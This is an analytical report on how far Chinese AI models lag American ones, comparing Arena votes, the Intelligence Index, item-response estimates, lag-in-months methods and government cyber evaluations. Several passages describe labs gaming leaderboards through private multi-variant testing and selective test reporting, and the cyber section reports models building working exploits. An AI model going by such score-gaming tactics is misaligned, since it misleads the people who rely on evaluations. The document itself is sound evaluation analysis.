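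A lead of a few days could still have fallen between these dates. Arena has released all its published rankings, in both versions, so anyone can get a definite count of reversals by checking the top model on each date.

Chinese models have done better in single categories. The most important case is Kimi K3's first place in web development in July 2026. In LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025), a Baidu model also ranked first in French without style control on 21 December 2025, with 1,503 points, one more than a Google model. This is weaker evidence because the Baidu model had only 179 votes, a margin of error of 47 points either way, and a plausible rank anywhere from 1 to 38. With style control, an xAI model had led the same category six days earlier. The more small categories a question includes, the more likely a Chinese model is to rank first in one of them by chance alone.

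### The dispute over fairness

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million Arena votes on 243 models and concluded that the site favoured a few large companies. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which has its own models on Arena, and they began the study after one of those models seemed to appear too rarely.

The best-known objection in "The Leaderboard Illusion" is that a company could privately test several unreleased versions of a model under false names and publish only the best score. The paper counts 27 such versions from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google between January and March 2025. The highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high, even if all the versions are equally good. To demonstrate this, the researchers entered the same Cohere model twice. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four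 other models between them.

Arena replied that any company could test privately, under a policy public since March 2024, and that the two copies' scores were within each other's margin of error. Both sides are right about the copies, because the difference in scores was noise, but a company that can enter twice and keep the better result still benefits from it.

They also disagreed about the size of the benefit. In their summary, Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, but in their main text they report about 50 points from twenty, so at least one figure must be wrong. Arena objected that the result depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions differ. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 versions and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes come in.

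Arena's estimate is plausible if the gain comes from luck alone. With 3,000 votes, the standard error was probably around 5 points, and the highest score among 50 equally good models will on average be about 2.25 standard errors too high, or 11 points. If the versions differ in quality, the gain is larger, but then the company has also found a version that voters like better. An error of 11 points would have been enough to reverse the 5-point gap of February 2025, but not the 39-point gap of March 2026.

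The blogger Willison thought Arena had not addressed the main problem, which was that hiding the other scores rewards companies for gaming the system. Meta had also entered a version of Llama 4 that was different from the one people could download. An Arena statement quoted by Willison (2025) described the entered version as "a customized model to optimize for human preference". In September 2025, Arena began marking the scores of privately tested models as preliminary until enough people had voted after the release.

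The other main objection was that a company whose models appear often collects more of the public's requests and can train on them. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2 per cent of the data and OpenAI 20.4 per cent, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7 per cent. Arena answered that open models made up 40.9 per cent, not the 8.8 per cent it attributed to the study. Most of that disagreement is about labels, because the study listed fully open-source models separately, with a further 8.9 per cent, which brings its total for open models to 38.6 per cent.

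To see how much the data helps, the team trained a small model three times with different amounts of Arena data. With none, the model won 23.5 per cent of comparisons with one of Meta's models on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from the site. When Arena data made up 70 per cent of the training mix, it won 49.9 per cent, a relative gain of 112 per cent. Its score on a general knowledge test fell slightly, from 66.5 to 65.9 per cent, so the improvement seems to have been specific to Arena. Arena pointed out that an AI model had judged these comparisons, and that the result is therefore weak evidence of how people would vote. Still, it would be surprising if training on real requests from the site gave no advantage there.

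These problems probably favoured the United States over China in early 2025. The best-known Chinese models were open-weight, and the companies with the most private tests and the most data were American. Neither side measured how much the problems affected the gap between the countries, so there is no good basis for subtracting a particular number of points from the American lead.

### What votes can and cannot show about ability

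Votes are good evidence of which answers people like when they bring their own questions. Chiang and colleagues found that ordinary voters largely agreed with experts, though that was in 2024, when models' mistakes were easier to spot. Conversations averaged only 1.3 turns. Singh and colleagues add that the site limited requests to 12,000 characters, which rules out work on long documents or large programs. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that such rankings measure how persuasive answers are to typical users, not performance in long tasks with real consequences. That seems too strong for requests whose answers a voter can check, such as a short piece of code, but about right for a multi-day research job.

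The voters aren't a representative sample. Only 6.2 per cent of requests were in Chinese in January 2025, so being especially good for Chinese users does little to raise a model's score. The published votes also don't identify voters, and one person may have cast many of them.

The November ranking suggests that everyday questions no longer separate the strongest models well. Claude Fable 5.2, which leads the Intelligence Index, was eighth on Arena with 1,502 points, one fewer than Claude Opus 4.6, which had joined the ranking nine months earlier. OpenAI was second on the Intelligence Index but had no model in Arena's top 15. Voters may be unable to see improvements that appear only in harder work.

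The same thing may be hiding changes in the gap between the countries. From March to November, the best American score on Arena rose from 1,503 to 1,527 and the best Chinese score from 1,464 to 1,488, so the gap stayed at 39 points. But over the autumn, the American lead on the Intelligence Index grew considerably. A Chinese lab could take first place on Arena by giving slightly better everyday answers while its models were still well behind at programming and research, so the chance of a Chinese lead on Arena is a poor estimate of the chance of a lead in general ability.

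## What averaged test scores show

A composite index is a weighted average of several test scores. It can cover work that most of Arena's voters couldn't judge, such as a long piece of research or a change to a large program. But somebody has to choose the tests and their weights, and twice in the autumn of 2026 those choices widened the gap between American and Chinese models by several points.

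### How the Intelligence Index is built

Artificial Analysis tests every model itself, under the same conditions and mainly in English. Since 27 October 2026, its Intelligence Index has had nine tests in four equally weighted categories. Five are held-out tests, whose questions or answers stay private so that labs can't train models on them.

| Category | Test | Weight | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
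| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase: tasks from long office projects | 15% | Yes |
| | AutomationBench-AA: routine work across business apps | 5% | Yes |
| | GDP.pdf: questions about long documents | 5% | No |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0: changes to real software | 15% | Yes |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0: jobs done by typed commands | 10% | No |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science: research tasks | 15% | No |
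| | CritPt v2: research-level physics problems | 10% | Yes |
| General | AA-Omniscience: facts, with credit for not inventing answers | 15% | Yes |
| | HLE-Diamond: very hard exam questions | 10% | No |

The total is a weighted sum:

Index = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₉s₉

Each s is a score from 0 to 100 and each w is a weight. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 46 per cent on FrontierCode, which gave it 0.15 × 46 = 6.9 index points.

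AA-Briefcase produces a rating, much like an Arena score, which Artificial Analysis converts to a percentage by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. Claude Sonnet 5.5's rating of 1,812 becomes 65.6 per cent, which contributes 9.8 points to the index. The divisor is effectively another weight, since dividing by 1,000 would make each rating point count twice as much.

The weights can decide who is ahead. Suppose an index has only two tests, an exam and a set of programming jobs. Model A scores 80 on the exam and 40 on the jobs, and model B scores 65 and 50. With equal weights, A leads by 60 to 57.5. If the publisher cuts the exam's weight to 30 per cent, B leads by 54.5 to 52, although neither model has changed. (They are level when the exam counts for 40 per cent.)

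Changing the weights can put B ahead of A only if B did better on at least one test. Kimi K3.1 Pro beat every American model on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in October, scoring 67 against the 59.1 that GPT-6 Astra had scored in September, so some set of weights would have put it first overall, though not a very natural one. If the other tests kept their relative weights, Terminal-Bench would have to count for about 62 per cent of the index, instead of 10, for Kimi to draw level with Astra.

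The launch posts give totals as whole numbers with no margin of error, but the number of tasks in each test can be used to estimate it roughly. Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 tasks, so a model that solves half of them has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, or 0.9 index points after weighting. Combining the errors for all the tests except AA-Briefcase gives a standard error of up to about 1.5 points for one model's total. A 3-point gap between two models could therefore be due in large part to which tasks the tests happened to include, but an 18-point gap could not.

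Grading adds some error too. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the AI models that grade three of the tests and updated a fourth test. Most totals moved by less than a point, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points, almost as much as the gap between the best American and Chinese models in July.

### The index through 2026

A test is saturated when the best models all score so high that it no longer separates them. Saturation shrinks the score gap even if the follower isn't catching up in underlying ability, because the leader has no room left to gain points. Replacing a saturated test with a harder one opens the gap again.

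Version 4.0 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index came out in January. VentureBeat reported that it dropped three tests AI companies had long cited in their marketing: MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) and LiveCodeBench (programming puzzles). OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored highest on the new version, with 51, according to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*.

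In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 4.1, which dropped IFBench, a test of following instructions, because it was saturated. It also gave more weight to agent tasks, in which a model works through many steps with a computer's tools. On 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 4.2, which dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, because it was also saturated, and added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf. Version 4.3, released later that month, adopted a harder edition of Terminal-Bench and replaced a banking customer-service test with AutomationBench-AA. Version 5 then removed an office-work test, a scientific programming test, a long-document test and the original Humanity's Last Exam.

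The private share grew with almost every version. Based on the published weights, it was 18 per cent in version 4.1, 40 in 4.2, 45 in 4.3 and 60 in 5.0. Artificial Analysis says the increase is meant to prevent gaming.

The next table follows the gap through these changes. The Chinese scores for June and September are for open-weight models.

| Date in 2026 | Version | Best American model | Best Chinese model | Gap |
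|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 June | 4.1 | Claude Fable 5: 60 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M3: 44 | 16 |
| 17 July | 4.1 | Claude Fable 5: 60 | Kimi K3: 57 | 3 |
| September | 4.3 | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra: 53 | Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3: 44 | 9 |
| 23 October | 4.3.2 | Claude Opus 5.5: 58 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 55 | 3 |
| 27 October | 5.0 | Claude Opus 5.5: 58 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 46 | 12 |
| 6 December | 5.0.2 | Claude Fable 5.2: 65 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 47 | 18 |

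The gap fell from 16 points to 3 with one release, which was real progress because the tests were unchanged. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) ranked Kimi K3 third overall, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8. In mid-June, when Claude Fable 5 was out of service, the gap to the best available American model was 12 points. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) also reported a three-point gap on 1 September, between the best open and closed models.

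In September, Kimi K3's score fell from 57 to 44 because the tests had become harder. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 vs Claude Sonnet 5* also gives the score of 44. Claude Fable 5 fell from 60 to 50, so the gap between these two unchanged models doubled from 3 points to 6. Two newer American models, which Artificial Analysis listed at 53, widened the September gap to 9 points. Moonshot therefore came within 3 points of the leading American model on two separate occasions, in July and in October, with a wider gap in between.

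### What version 5 did to Chinese models

Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on both version 4.3 and version 5, while Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 55 to 46. Other Chinese models fell even further. GLM-5.3 dropped from 44 to 32 while GPT-6 Astra rose from 53 to 57, widening the gap between them from 9 points to 25.

Scores that Artificial Analysis published for single tests show where Kimi's 12-point deficit came from:

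| Test | Weight | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Index points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 59 | 34 | 3.75 |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | 68 | 37 | 3.1 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 46 | 28 at most | at least 2.7 |
| CritPt v2 | 10% | 61 | 45 | 1.6 |

These four tests account for at least 11 of the 12 points, and all four were new or revised. The two models scored nearly the same on the other five tests combined.

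The gap between US and Chinese models seems to have widened because the new tests measure skills at which Chinese models are weaker, especially long research tasks. 祁, who works in AI in China, also thinks the new tests exposed a gap that the old ones had partly hidden. Chinese labs may instead have tuned their models to public tests and lost that advantage when more of the index became private, but the scores don't support this explanation very well. Kimi's two largest deficits were on HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, which are both public. Terminal-Bench-Science was too new for anyone to have trained on it, but HLE-Diamond is a refined version of a well-known exam, and a lab that had trained on the exam's questions should have done well there.

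Biased judging may affect some scores, but it can't explain much of the 12 points. Artificial Analysis grades AA-Briefcase with three AI models to limit favouritism towards any one model family, but all three come from US companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google). However, AA-Briefcase isn't among the tests that produced the 12 points, and Terminal-Bench-Science, which contributed the most, uses automatic pass-or-fail checks.

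Some of the change also comes from how the score is calculated. CritPt v2 has 70 problems, but the index leaves out 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. If Kimi and Claude would both solve those 30, their 16-point gap on the remaining 40 would be about 9 points on the full set. The harder selection makes the same difference in ability look larger, though neither figure is more correct.

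Kimi's fall in rank also has two causes, the new tests in version 5 and the American models released afterwards. 祁 reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro was fourth on the old version and twelfth on 6 December. On the day version 5 came out, Anthropic and OpenAI held the first five places and Google's Gemini 4 Argon was sixth with a score of 50, so Kimi was seventh at best. The new tests therefore lowered its rank by at least three places, and the later American models lowered it by at most five.

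The December scores of 65 and 47 come from the copy of Artificial Analysis's chart that 祁 published, and they are consistent with the company's October figures. Kimi's extra point may come from a November patch, in which Artificial Analysis regraded all models on CritPt. Between 23 October and 6 December the gap grew by 15 points. The new tests added 9 points, and the new American models added 6 (the leader's 7-point gain minus Kimi's one). This split is approximate because nobody knows how many points Claude Fable 5.2 would have gained on the old tests.

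### Bloomberg Intelligence's 3 per cent

Three weeks before version 5, the press was reporting a record-low American lead, based on figures from Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm. TNW's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reported that the Chinese shortfall had averaged 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year before falling to 9 per cent in May and 6 per cent in June. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported that it was about 3 per cent by October, after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash.

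观察者网's *最新报告：美国对华AI领先优势降至3%，历史最低* (2026) ("Latest report: US AI lead over China falls to 3%, a record low") gives the scores behind the last figure. They come from LiveBench, another composite of questions, puzzles and tasks, where DeepSeek's model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best scored 83.4. The 2.3-point gap is 2.8 per cent of Anthropic's score, so the "3 per cent" is almost certainly this gap, rounded. The earlier figures probably come from LiveBench too, since TNW mentions its ranking in the same report.

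This ratio makes more sense than the 2.7 per cent that Stanford HAI calculated from Arena scores, because zero on LiveBench means no credit. But it shrinks as both models' scores approach 100. DeepSeek lost 18.9 points and Anthropic lost 16.6, so DeepSeek's losses were 14 per cent larger. Bloomberg Intelligence seems to have divided the LiveBench gap by the leader's score. The same calculation on the Intelligence Index gives an American lead of 5 per cent on 23 October, 21 per cent on 27 October and 28 per cent in early December.

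The choice of tests affects the measured gap more than the arithmetic does. On LiveBench, V4.1 Flash had 97 per cent of the leader's score. On version 5 of the Intelligence Index, an October update of the same model scored 32 against the leader's 58, or 55 per cent. On Terminal-Bench-Science it solved 13 per cent of the research tasks, while GPT-6 Astra solved 63 per cent. A model can be nearly as good as the leader at short questions and still be far behind on tasks with many steps.

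Robert Lea, who wrote the Bloomberg Intelligence report, warned that such rankings change. The series is good evidence that Chinese models caught up on LiveBench between May and October, but it understated the overall gap even at the time, and it came out before the American releases of November.

### A wide gap and a short lag

On 3 December, when the score gap on the Intelligence Index was around 18 points, Raschka put the best open-weight model only 93 days behind. The two figures are compatible because the score gap is the number of points the leader has gained since it had the follower's current score, and a fast-improving leader can gain many points in three months.

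On the Progress Index, which Raschka used, American models first reached Kimi's level at the start of September. By December they had gained another 31 points, about 10 a month. If they had gained 3 points a month, the same three-month lag would have meant a gap of only 9 points.

Raschka also calculated the lag of earlier open-weight models on the day their weights came out. It was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag of 64 days was shorter than any of these, so judged by lag alone, China looked closer than before, even though the score gap had just quadrupled on the newest tests.

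The lag is a coarse measure, however, because it is counted from the release of a particular model, and the frontier rises in steps. Ergo, an American open-weight model from Amazon, scored 323, only 14 points below Kimi, but its lag was 177 days, almost twice Kimi's, because it was counted from the release of Claude Fable 5 in June. If Kimi had scored slightly higher than Claude Fable 5.1, its lag would have been counted from a later American release and would have been shorter, perhaps by weeks.

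### Whether to update or freeze an index

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) argues that measuring all past models with a single set of tests is a mistake, because "every benchmark is a product of a particular era". An index frozen in January 2026 would contain tests on which the best models scored close to the maximum by the summer. The gap between US and Chinese models on that index would shrink towards zero regardless of how they compared on harder work, and a chance difference of a point or two could then put a Chinese model ahead.

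The case for freezing the index version is that a forecaster should be predicting AI, not the publisher's decisions. Artificial Analysis had ten versions of its index in 2026, counting patches. In September it said that it had held updates back to keep the index stable during major model launches. This helps readers compare new models, but it makes the date of the next change hard to predict.

So far, none of these changes has altered which country led, but one easily could have in October. If Kimi K3.1 Pro had scored four points more on the old version, it would have led by 59 to 58 on 23 October and almost certainly lost the lead four days later. A question about whether a Chinese model would lead at any time, with no minimum duration, would then have resolved yes, while a question about the last day of the month would have resolved no.

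Freezing is also difficult in practice because publishers rarely keep running old tests on new models. Artificial Analysis moves its published scores to each new version. Raschka (2026), who keeps a gallery of model designs, saved the old scores from 24 October, but models released later have no score on that version. The new version, version 5, also covered few models at first. At the start of November, only 15 of the 87 gallery models with an Artificial Analysis page had a total score on it.

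Converting old scores into new ones doesn't work either. When a statistics office changes the basket of goods in a price index, it can join the old and new series at a month when it has both. That method would work here only if every model's score changed by about the same amount. From version 4.3 to version 5, however, GPT-6 Astra gained 4 points and GLM-5.3 lost 12.

A change of version is less likely to alter the answer to a question about who leads than to one about the size of the gap, so the model question for 2027 uses whichever version is current. Forecasters still have to allow for new tests during the year. Harder tests widened the American lead in both September and October. Two cases are few, but the pattern has a plausible explanation. Publishers replace tests on which the best models already score near the maximum, and those are the tests on which a follower has had the easiest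 time catching up.

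## Estimates of underlying ability and of the lag in months

Statistical estimates of ability account for how hard each test is, so saturated tests and the publisher's choice of weights distort them less than they distort an averaged score. These estimates are in points, which have to be converted into months to give a lag. For Chinese models released in 2026, the estimated lag ranged from about two months to about ten, depending on the tests and the conversion method.

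### Item response theory

Item response theory is a method for estimating test-takers' ability and the difficulty of questions together, on one scale. Suppose Ann gets 80 per cent on an easy exam paper and Ben gets 50 per cent on a hard one. Their marks aren't directly comparable, but Cara got 90 per cent on the easy paper and 30 per cent on the hard one, so both can be compared with her. The comparison works best in odds, the chance of getting a question right divided by the chance of getting it wrong. On the easy paper, Cara's odds were 9 and Ann's were 4, a ratio of 2.25. On the hard paper, Ben's odds were 1 and Cara's were 3/7, a ratio of about 2.3. Multiplying the two ratios gives Ben about five times Ann's odds on any given question, although his mark was 30 points lower.

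The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models, treats models as the students and single benchmark tasks as the questions. For its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) used the simplest form of the theory. A model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. A model one unit more able succeeds 73 per cent of the time, and one two units more able succeeds 88 per cent of the time. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the successes and failures, much as Arena computes its ratings from votes.

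CAISI publishes abilities on a scale where every 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. It put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800, each with an error of 28 points either way. The difference of 460 points multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14, though the errors mean the factor could be anything from 11 to 18. GPT-5.5 therefore has about a 93 per cent chance on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, and about a 60 per cent chance on one that V4 Pro solves 10 per cent of the time. A large difference in ability hardly shows on easy tests, because where V4 Pro already succeeds 90 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 can only raise that to 99 per cent.

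Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) works with scores on whole benchmarks and adds a second number for each one, its slope:

expected score = σ(slope × (ability − difficulty))

As scaling01 explains, a benchmark's difficulty is the ability at which a model scores 50 per cent, and its slope is how sharply scores rise around that point. If two benchmarks both have a difficulty of 150 but have slopes of 0.1 and 0.4, a model with an ability of 155 will score 62 per cent on the first and 88 per cent on the second. A model that scores 62 per cent on the second has an ability of only about 151. The same lead in percentage points can therefore mean different leads in ability.

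The ECI's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and every other score can change when new results come in. DeepSeek-V3.2's score rose from 144.6 in Epoch AI's figures from around the end of 2025 to 146.5 in those from May 2026, although the model hadn't changed.

### Three ways to get from points to months

Labs release models in steps, so an American model seldom has exactly the same score as a given Chinese one. scaling01 describes three ways to handle this and applies them to Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026. scaling01 put Kimi K3 at 155.5 on the ECI.

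The nearest American model that is better than Kimi, GPT-5.4 Pro, came out on 5 March. This puts the lag at 4.4 months at least, because American labs had passed Kimi's level by that date. The nearest weaker one, GPT-5.3-Codex, came out on 5 February, which puts the lag at 5.3 months at most. A third method fits a line to each country's successive best models and measures how far apart in time the two lines are, which gives 6.1 months.

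The third answer falls outside the range of the other two, probably because Kimi K3 was above the Chinese trend line. scaling01 prefers the trend lines because they depend less on any one release, but concedes that they hide a sudden change of pace. Since the trend lines measure how far behind Chinese labs usually are, the neighbouring models are a better guide to how far behind they were in July.

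All three figures also look more exact than they are. The 90 per cent interval for Kimi K3's score ran from 153.9 to 158.2. On Epoch AI's May figures, the lower end is just above GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, which gives a lag of seven months. The upper end is between GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro, which gives a lag of three to four months. The error in the score therefore affects the estimated lag more than the choice between neighbours and lines does.

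The choice of index matters at least as much. Using the same methods on the Intelligence Index, scaling01 estimated a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months from neighbouring models and 2.9 months from trend lines. Kimi K3 had done much better on that index's tests than on FrontierMath, where it was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a model then seven months old.

Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) appeared the day after Kimi K3 launched and relied largely on Arena's text ranking, where the model had beaten Claude Opus 4.8. *On Kimi K3*, by thezvi, was more cautious and put the model at least four months behind, with a median guess of six. This estimate is a judgement, but it agrees well with the ECI.

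### Averages over longer periods

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have lagged American models by an average of seven months since 2023. For each day, it took the best Chinese model available and counted back to the last day when the best American model was no better, treating scores within one point of each other as equal. These daily lags ranged from 4 to 14 months. The longest was behind GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and no Chinese model surpassed until May 2024.

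This count is sensitive to small changes in the scores. In the older figures, no Chinese model had come within a point of OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, so the lag at the end of that year was more than eight months. After the recalculation, a revision of less than two points, DeepSeek-V3.2 was within a point of both o3 and xAI's Grok 4. The next higher-scoring American model was GPT-5, released in August, so the same rule gives a lag of about five months at the end of 2025.

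For January to May 2026, Epoch AI measured an average lag of four months between closed models and open-weight models, the best of which were Chinese ones such as Kimi K2.6. It drew many random samples from the benchmark scores and recalculated every model's ability each time. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up with an older closed model if the open-weight model came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of these recalculations. The average lag was six months when Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model's main estimate to be strictly higher. The 5 per cent rule favours the open-weight model, and it shortens the lag more when the data are noisier. The average gap in points, which doesn't depend on either rule, was 8, with a 90 per cent interval of 7 to 11.

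CAISI estimated a longer lag of about eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it found about as capable as GPT-5, from a fit to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. This is closer to Epoch AI's result than it seems, because the lag on the ECI depends on which American model one counts from. The best American score stayed near 150 from GPT-5's release in August 2025 until mid-November, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 153.5. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, five months after Gemini 3 Pro and more than eight months after GPT-5.

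In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated that model, released on 16 June, level overall with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. That is a lag of six months, but the drop from eight is not good evidence that China was catching up, because CAISI had changed its tests. In the spring, CAISI gave equal weight to five fields, including abstract reasoning. Its results included only one abstract reasoning test, a set of puzzles called ARC-AGI-2 on which V4 Pro was far behind, so this test may have made up a fifth of the total. The July estimate used 15 benchmarks, and ARC-AGI-2 was not among them.

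Estimates from the autumn are mostly for single skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that collects its research on the subject, gives a lag of about seven months in September on a test of reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly. For general ability, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record ECI score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November, up from 160 for Claude Fable 5 in the summer. Recalculations have usually moved scores by no more than two or three points, so unless Epoch AI has changed the scale, most of that rise is real. A Chinese model would have needed a score of about 166, more than ten points above the estimate for Kimi K3, to stay eight points behind.

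### Tests chosen by the developer

DeepSeek's own results implied a much shorter lag than CAISI's. On the tests in DeepSeek's technical report, V4 Pro was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both only about two months old. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results. A lab that chooses afterwards can make its model look better without reporting any false numbers. If its model and a rival are equally good, its model will win about 20 of 40 tests by chance, and the lab can publish only those 20.

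CAISI's scores, in per cent, show where the two pictures diverge:

| Test | Field | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| PortBench | Software | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 46 | 63 | 79 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| FrontierScience | Science | 74 | 72 | 79 |
| GPQA Diamond | Science | 90 | 91 | 96 |
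| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 97 | 92 | 100 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 96 | 94 | 99 |

On the last six tests, V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 have almost the same average, 88 and 87 per cent. On the first three, V4 Pro averages 41 and Claude 56. PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 keep their questions at least partly private, so the gap may be wider there because DeepSeek had trained on public tests or very similar questions. But the first three tests are also the hardest, and a real difference in ability would show up most clearly there. The table can't separate these explanations. The best comparison within one field is between the two software tests, where V4 Pro was 5 points behind Claude on the public one and 16 behind on PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language.

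*How far behind are open models* (Ihle et al., 2026) has broader evidence on private tests. It covers 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private, and measures the time between a closed model first passing a score threshold and an open-weight model passing the same one. The thresholds were usually 5 percentage points apart. For example, DeepSeek-R1 passed several thresholds in January 2025 that OpenAI's o1-preview had passed 4.3 months earlier. By spring 2026 the lag was 4 to 6 months on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on the private ones. Restricting the analysis to Chinese models made almost no difference from July 2024 onwards.

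The private figure may be somewhat too high. Evaluators who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through hosts other than the companies' own services, and faults in that hosting can lower the scores. Closed models also get tested more often, which gives them more chances to pass a threshold early by luck. OpenAI had access to some FrontierMath problems, which could have helped its models on that benchmark. Still, it would take a lot of faulty hosting to account for four months.

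Moonshot's launch results for Kimi K3 are a more extreme case of selection. By scaling01's count, Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Twelve of the benchmarks were vision tests and twelve were agent tasks. None covered cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or work with very long documents, and there was little serious mathematics. Thezvi points out that Moonshot also ran everything at maximum effort, which typically uses many more tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) than similar tests of the American models. A count of wins also ignores margins, so a narrow win on a vision test counts as much as a heavy defeat in programming. The results are good evidence that Kimi K3 was near the frontier in coding, as scaling01 accepts, but they can't show that it was better overall than the two American models it beat on most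 tests.

Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which would have put it three weeks to two months behind. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for coding, but it scored 42 per cent on PortBench, well below the older Claude Opus 4.6.

### Cybersecurity

Governments have studied the lag most closely in cybersecurity, because anyone can remove the safeguards from a downloadable model. The government tests are long and hard, and labs rarely advertise results on them.

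In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute published its first estimate in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which gives a lag of 4 to 7 months for recent open-weight models, compared with 6 to 10 months for those released from January to September 2025. The 4-month figure comes from 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. On these, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. The 7-month figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. In one, a 32-step attack on a company that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

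AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it had fewer such tests. It also can't tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long plan. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it has probably underestimated them slightly.

The UK and US governments tested Kimi K3 together a week after its launch. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that on the same simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the attack on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models did so in six and seven.

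The other test was ExploitBench, in which models try to turn 41 known flaws in Google Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. The most serious result is running the attacker's own code on the target. Kimi K3 never did this, while the best American models did it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. UK AISI and CAISI gave no lag in months. They estimated Kimi K3's cyber ability from ExploitBench alone, so the estimate had a wider margin of error than those for other models. The results show that a model within three points of the lead on the Intelligence Index could be far behind on difficult attacks.

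That weakness didn't last long. By the end of October, according to Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 had built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each, starting from security fixes that users had not yet received. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, also found that it could build complete attacks without human help, and cited CAISI's 17 September finding that it was the most cyber-capable open-weight model. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but Epoch AI's result is consistent with theirs. The American models had also improved. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimated that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier, using a version of the ECI built for cybersecurity.

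### Objections to CAISI's figures

CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, and the US government has an interest in the result. That interest could bias the findings in either direction, since an agency might want American models to look strong or Chinese ones to look threatening. Some of the findings favour the Chinese models. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks. In CAISI's evaluation, GLM-5.2 also scored slightly higher than Claude Opus 4.8 on GPQA Diamond and two of the three mathematics tests.

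Outsiders can't check PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, although a published test soon stops being a fair one. It is somewhat reassuring that V4 Pro was just as far behind on ARC-AGI-2, which a separate foundation made. A commenter on Ihle and colleagues' post found that CAISI's ARC-AGI-2 scores for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 were both about six points lower than the foundation's own. CAISI calculates the score differently, so the two sets aren't strictly comparable, but they show no sign that CAISI favours American models.

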